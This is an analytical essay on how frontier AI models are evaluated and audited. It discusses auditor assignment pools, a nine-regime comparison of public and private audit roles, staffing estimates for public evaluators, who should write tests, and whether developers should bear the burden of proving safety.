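Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because many auditors could take the same pollution readings. AI evaluators are more specialised. Suppose three are available to look for a biological danger. One specialises in biology and would find it 80% of the time, while the other two would each find it 30% of the time. Choosing at random gives a 47% chance of finding it. A developer that wanted the truth would raise that to 80% by choosing the specialist, while one that didn't would lower it to 30% by choosing one of the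 others.

A pool's managers could choose at random among testers with the right skills, but if only two qualify, a developer can guess who will be chosen. They could also combine specialists in one team, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests. Either way, the managers have to judge who is skilled, which gives them considerable power.

That makes control of the board important. If developers held five of the nine seats, they could outvote everyone else on which methods and testers to approve. A pool under their control could do more damage than one lenient testing firm, because it would send lenient testers to every developer. Keeping developers in a minority would help, but the other members might still depend on industry experts to explain the choices.

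*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need government approval. The body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed and funded mainly through fees on public companies. Those companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the precedent supports using a levy to fund inspections of auditors' work but doesn't show that a levy can fund the audits themselves.

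Assigning testers also takes time. Suppose a pool needs two weeks to choose a tester, and the tester needs another two to learn the developer's systems. If each week of delay costs the developer $10 million in sales, it would lose $40 million before testing began, almost as much as the $47 million levy. The pool could avoid most of this delay by assigning testers before a model was finished and keeping them with the same developer for several releases, though the factory audits are a reason to limit how long they stay.

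## Which evaluations should be public and which private?

A fund that assigns testers to developers would not settle which tests officials should run themselves. Two related publications offer a way to decide. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who audits other high-risk industries and draws lessons for AI. An Oxford memo by Thurnherr and colleagues adapts that framework to the narrower question of who should develop AI evaluations. Merlin Stein, Robert Trager and Amin Oueslati worked on both, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

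### Nine audit regimes

Stein and colleagues chose eight American audit regimes and one European one, which cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, large online platforms (the European case), and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. In each regime, someone has to develop the audit's rules and methods, collect the evidence and judge it. For an aircraft, that might mean setting the force a wing must withstand, loading a wing until it bends, and deciding whether the design passes.

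The researchers scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, using public data to stand in for things they couldn't easily measure.

| Factor | What stood in for it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the international technical standards, and the share still being written |
| Harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact of a related accident in Britain's National Risk Register |
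| Cost of verifying a company's claims | How invasive the audit is, from a check of its logic to experiments in real conditions |
| Sensitivity of the information | Strictest official secrecy rules that apply to it |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index |
| Rarity of the auditors' skills | Typical salary |
| Public attention | Number of news search results |

The researchers call the first four factors together "criticality". The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so it is higher when a few firms dominate. For AI, they assumed two developers with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. This gives an index of 1,875, well above the 1,000 they treated as high.

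| Regime | Average score | Steps in which a public body takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | All three |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 | All three |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1.86 | Two |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Developing the rules |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | Developing the rules |
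| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing the rules |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing the rules |

Public bodies do more where the scores are higher. But the study describes how governments have arranged audits and doesn't measure which arrangements work best. Following earlier theory, Stein and colleagues assume that an audit works better when the auditor suits the industry's conditions.

A government that copied the pattern could repeat its mistakes, as two of the low scorers, company audits and credit ratings, suggest. Private firms do both, and the failures at Enron and in the mortgage market happened under such arrangements. Credit ratings scored low for harm to outsiders partly because the closest event in the risk register was a technology failure at a retail bank, which has little to do with a misleading rating.

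AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be. The low end falls between the scores for credit ratings and power grids, where public bodies only write the rules, and the high end is above the score for nuclear plants. The scores therefore can't determine how public AI testing should be until someone judges how severe and uncertain the risks are.

### Dividing the work

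Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. A firm that the company selects is suitable only if people understand the risks well and the testing is standardised.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large number of audits that don't involve sensitive information favours private firms.
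3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

They apply the steps separately to a developer's governance, its security and its models.

| Audit | Developing it | Collecting evidence | Judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as how the company manages risk | All parties may contribute | Private auditors, with the developer's help | Private auditors, overseen by a public body |
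| Security against theft and intrusion | All parties may contribute | Private auditors, unless disclosure of the information would harm the public | The same |
| Model, with standard questions and ordinary access | All parties may contribute | Private auditors | Private auditors, overseen by a public body |
| Model, for critical risks, with inside access and sensitive information | All parties may contribute | Public body or experts it appoints, with the developer's help | Public body or experts it appoints |

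Many tests fall between the last two rows. For example, a study of whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen concerns a critical risk, but may need only ordinary access to the model and no secret information.

One organisation also doesn't have to do both of the last two steps. A forum post, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, separates generating facts from analysing evidence and suggests that one organisation probably shouldn't do both, because the skills probably differ. For instance, a private team could measure how often a model completes a dangerous task, and officials could decide whether that rate is acceptable.

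The division can change over time. In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left some auditing to private firms. Officials could do the same with AI by running a new test themselves until others can repeat it reliably. But a new model may make the test obsolete before that happens.

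### How many officials would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction, such as the United States or the EU, could need hundreds of public staff to audit AI if the risks stay high and a few developers dominate. They used two methods and call the result a rough first estimate.

The first estimate compares AI with other industries by the number of public audit staff per billion dollars of revenue. American aviation had about 1,820 such staff and $63 billion of revenue, or 29 per billion. The researchers put the American generative AI industry's revenue at $25 billion in 2024, so the same ratio gives about 720 people. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200 people, and the ratio for company accounts gives fewer than 30.

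The researchers acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to how much testing an industry needs. Anthropic alone, with revenue of $47 billion a year, would get about 1,360 public auditors under the aviation ratio, even if it released no more models than before.

The second estimate comes from 11 specialists at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits, who were asked how many people it would take to audit one model in a highly critical industry. Their answers put four kinds of work at 10 to 100 people for a month each: expert attacks on the model, attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects. That adds up to 40 to 400 person-months per model, so auditing ten such models a year would take 33 to 333 people working full time. The British institute's technical staff of more than 100 falls within this range, but the range is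 too wide to show whether that is enough.

### Who should write the tests?

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop a test.

| Who writes it | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, security and access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to help outside evaluators develop |
| The institute with contracted experts | Adds specialist knowledge without giving up secrecy | Expensive and harder to coordinate |
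| Outsiders with a grant | Room to experiment and to replicate each other's work | Officials have less control over quality |
| The developer | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest |

The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among them but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it demands, the secrecy of the information, the urgency of the test, and whether the writer has good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, how much it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily others could verify that it works.

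A government would then rule out any candidate who lacks the necessary skills, clearances, access or money. Among the rest, it would ask who would be quickest, and whether they are independent enough for a risk this serious. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, officials should also ask whether they would notice a defective test, and how soon.

The memo might allow developers to write tests that officials can check. If a developer writes a hacking test with a fixed set of tasks and automatic scoring, officials can run it on several models and see whether known experts and known weak models score as expected. If the developer instead relies on its staff's judgement during weeks of informal probing, officials would have great difficulty telling a poor test from a safe model, so the memo might not allow the developer to do that kind of testing alone.

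### Three cases

Neither framework is precise enough to give an automatic answer. The table shows how they apply to three cases that differ in secrecy, access and who would suffer from a mistake. The researchers discuss a case similar to the first, and the answers for the other two are inferences from their reasoning.

| Case | Stein and colleagues' steps | The memo's sorting | What the answer turns on |
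|---|---|---|---|
| Test of weapons knowledge that uses classified information | Public body or experts it appoints | Government institute writes it | Whether the test needs the secrets |
| Check that a developer follows its published safety framework | Private auditor under public oversight | Several parties could write the checks, but not the developer alone | Who selects the auditor, and whether it also judges the framework |
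| Accuracy of a hospital's chatbot | Private, unless the chatbot works as a medical device | Probably the hospital or a specialist it hires | Whether the chatbot gives medical advice |

Suppose officials want to know whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and the test draws on classified data about engineered pathogens. The possible harm is huge, the information is dangerous, and a thorough test needs inside access to the model. Under both frameworks, the work therefore goes to government. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also says outside assessors may be especially helpful in classified or highly specialised fields, where a company may lack the data or expertise.

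It is harder to judge whether a test needs classified information at all, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating that need. Many biological tests ask whether a model can explain a laboratory method or work out why an experiment failed, and specialists can write those without a security clearance. For an uplift study using unclassified information, the memo recommends that government fund several outside groups, and perhaps require developers to write verifiable tests too. Who should do the work therefore depends on whether the test uses classified information, even when the danger being tested is the same. An unclassified test would also let more people check the questions and results, which would stay inside government if the test were classified.

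A developer's safety framework might promise a hacking test before every release and a report of the result to the board. To check that the developer kept this promise, an auditor would read records, interview staff and compare dates. Compliance auditors already do similar work in other industries, and most of the information wouldn't help an attacker. Stein and colleagues therefore favour private auditors, with a public body that accredits them and penalises poor work. The memo is less useful here because it is about tests of models, but its question about verification leads to the same answer, since a second auditor could read the same records.

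A public body could carry out ten audits a year of developers' risk and quality management with about eight full-time staff. This assumes the highest staffing estimate, in which each audit, including the final judgement, takes about 38 weeks of one person's work. Efficiency is therefore a weaker reason to use private auditors than freeing scarce officials for secret or highly technical work.

If private firms do the audits, it still matters who picks the firm, since a developer could choose a lenient one. An audit can also grow from a routine check that the developer ran the promised test into a judgment of whether that test was good enough, which requires the expertise and independence that the frameworks demand for critical risks.

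Stein and colleagues leave audits of AI products out of their recommendations, but one of their nine cases is medical software, where the regulator takes part in all three steps. A hospital chatbot that tells visitors when the pharmacy closes has little in common with such software. The hospital can check the answers against its own timetable and has good reason to. Following the steps would leave this check to the hospital or a firm it hires, especially since thousands of hospitals might need similar ones.

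A chatbot that tells patients whether chest pain needs an ambulance is much closer to the regulated case. Patients would bear most of the harm from a wrong answer, and few could judge it themselves. Public approval makes more sense here, although the regulator would still need evidence from the hospital's own patients. The hospital's doctors might write the questions and run the test while the regulator sets the highest acceptable error rate. The memo has no separate category for a customer that writes its own tests, even though the hospital may know more about the task than the developer or the government.

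### How far to rely on markets and developers

Stein and colleagues argue for direct public testing, but only for the most critical audits. A public body can get security clearances and legal powers, and it doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. Stein and colleagues propose funding the testing through both taxes and industry fees. The main drawback is that public bodies find it harder to hire quickly or shift staff when the work changes. They would also be hard to replace if a minister cut their budget or narrowed their remit.

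Thurnherr and colleagues share that worry and would build up a private market so that government institutes don't become a "single point of failure". This puts them closer to Gillian Hadfield, Jack Clark and Fathom, who favour licensed private regulators or verifiers. The memo proposes that officials accredit evaluators, publish free testing tools and, for a few years, subsidise newcomers or take on some of their legal liability. Officials could also negotiate access to models on the evaluators' behalf, because an accredited evaluator might still be given only three days and a shared connection.

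Some of the memo's contributors work at the British institute, and others work at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which might benefit from a larger market. The contributors also worry that if officials specify too precisely what they want tested, private evaluators may stop looking for anything else.

The Frontier Model Forum would leave developers in charge of assessing whether their models have dangerous abilities and whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders would complement the internal team's work without replacing it. They could, for example, repeat the developer's most worrying test or check the reasoning behind its decision to release the model. The Forum argues that internal teams know the system best, that few outside organisations can do such testing, and that every outsider with access adds a security risk.

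The developer would also decide when to call in outsiders and how deeply they should look. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while a model near one might benefit from tests designed by outsiders. This saves effort if the developer's first assessment is right, but a developer that badly underestimates its model's danger will request only a light check when a thorough one is most needed. A public body could reduce this risk by choosing a few apparently safe models for full testing.

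### Who should have to prove what?

Gabriel Alfour, who helped found the campaign group ControlAI, thinks none of these arrangements should be a priority. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, he argues that evaluators let developers carry on until the public, through nonprofits and government agencies, proves that a particular model is dangerous. He thinks developers should instead have to prove that their research won't kill everyone, because leading experts have warned of extinction and still disagree about how likely it is and how to prevent it.

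Alfour also argues that a test achieves little if no law stops a developer from releasing a model that fails, and that evaluators draw money and attention away from campaigns for such a law. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that policies built on evaluations place fairly little burden on industry, which gives some support to the suspicion that testing is the easy option. Alfour has a stake in the argument, since he wants donors to move their money from evaluators to groups like his own. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) had already criticised policy organisations for caring too much about respectability when most lawmakers hadn't heard of the extinction risk.

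Readers replied to his post that relevant laws do exist, citing the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. Few of these laws require a developer to prove safety before release, so these examples address only part of his complaint. Others argued that lawmakers can more easily require testing once competent testers exist. This is plausible, and the FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers in this way. Still, nobody has measured whether evaluators have made strict laws more likely or made them seem less necessary.

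A milder objection is to keep the evaluations but change what happens when they find nothing. *Shifting the burden of proof* proposes that developers gather evidence of safety and that a government or government-approved body review it before release. This would work like drug approval, where the manufacturer pays for the trials and the regulator decides whether they are convincing. The post gives a moral reason for placing the duty to produce evidence on developers, and also a practical one: they have more money, expertise and access than any outside evaluator.

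Under this version, developers would do more of the testing and public bodies would do more of the judging. It conflicts more with the Forum's view of who should decide than with its view of who should run the tests. The Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the errors a reviewer should look for in a developer's reasoning.

The burden of proof can matter more than who runs the test. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and tests expose six of them. If officials block only models shown to be dangerous, four dangerous models and all 90 safe ones go on sale. Now suppose that developers must prove their models are safe, and that one dangerous model and 45 safe ones meet the standard. This stricter rule stops three more dangerous models but also holds back 45 safe ones, so it is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does more than 15 times as much harm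 as holding back a safe one. People who think the harm could include extinction will readily accept that it does, while people who expect mostly limited accidents may not.

Both sides also need to say what would count as proof. *Shifting the burden of proof* says researchers have no concrete answer yet, and the AI Security Institute says its own tests can't certify a system as safe. If the standard were proof beyond doubt, no advanced model could meet it today, and the rule would amount to a ban. Alfour would accept that result. A government that wanted some models to reach the market would have to set a lower standard, and would need officials who could tell when a developer's evidence fell short.
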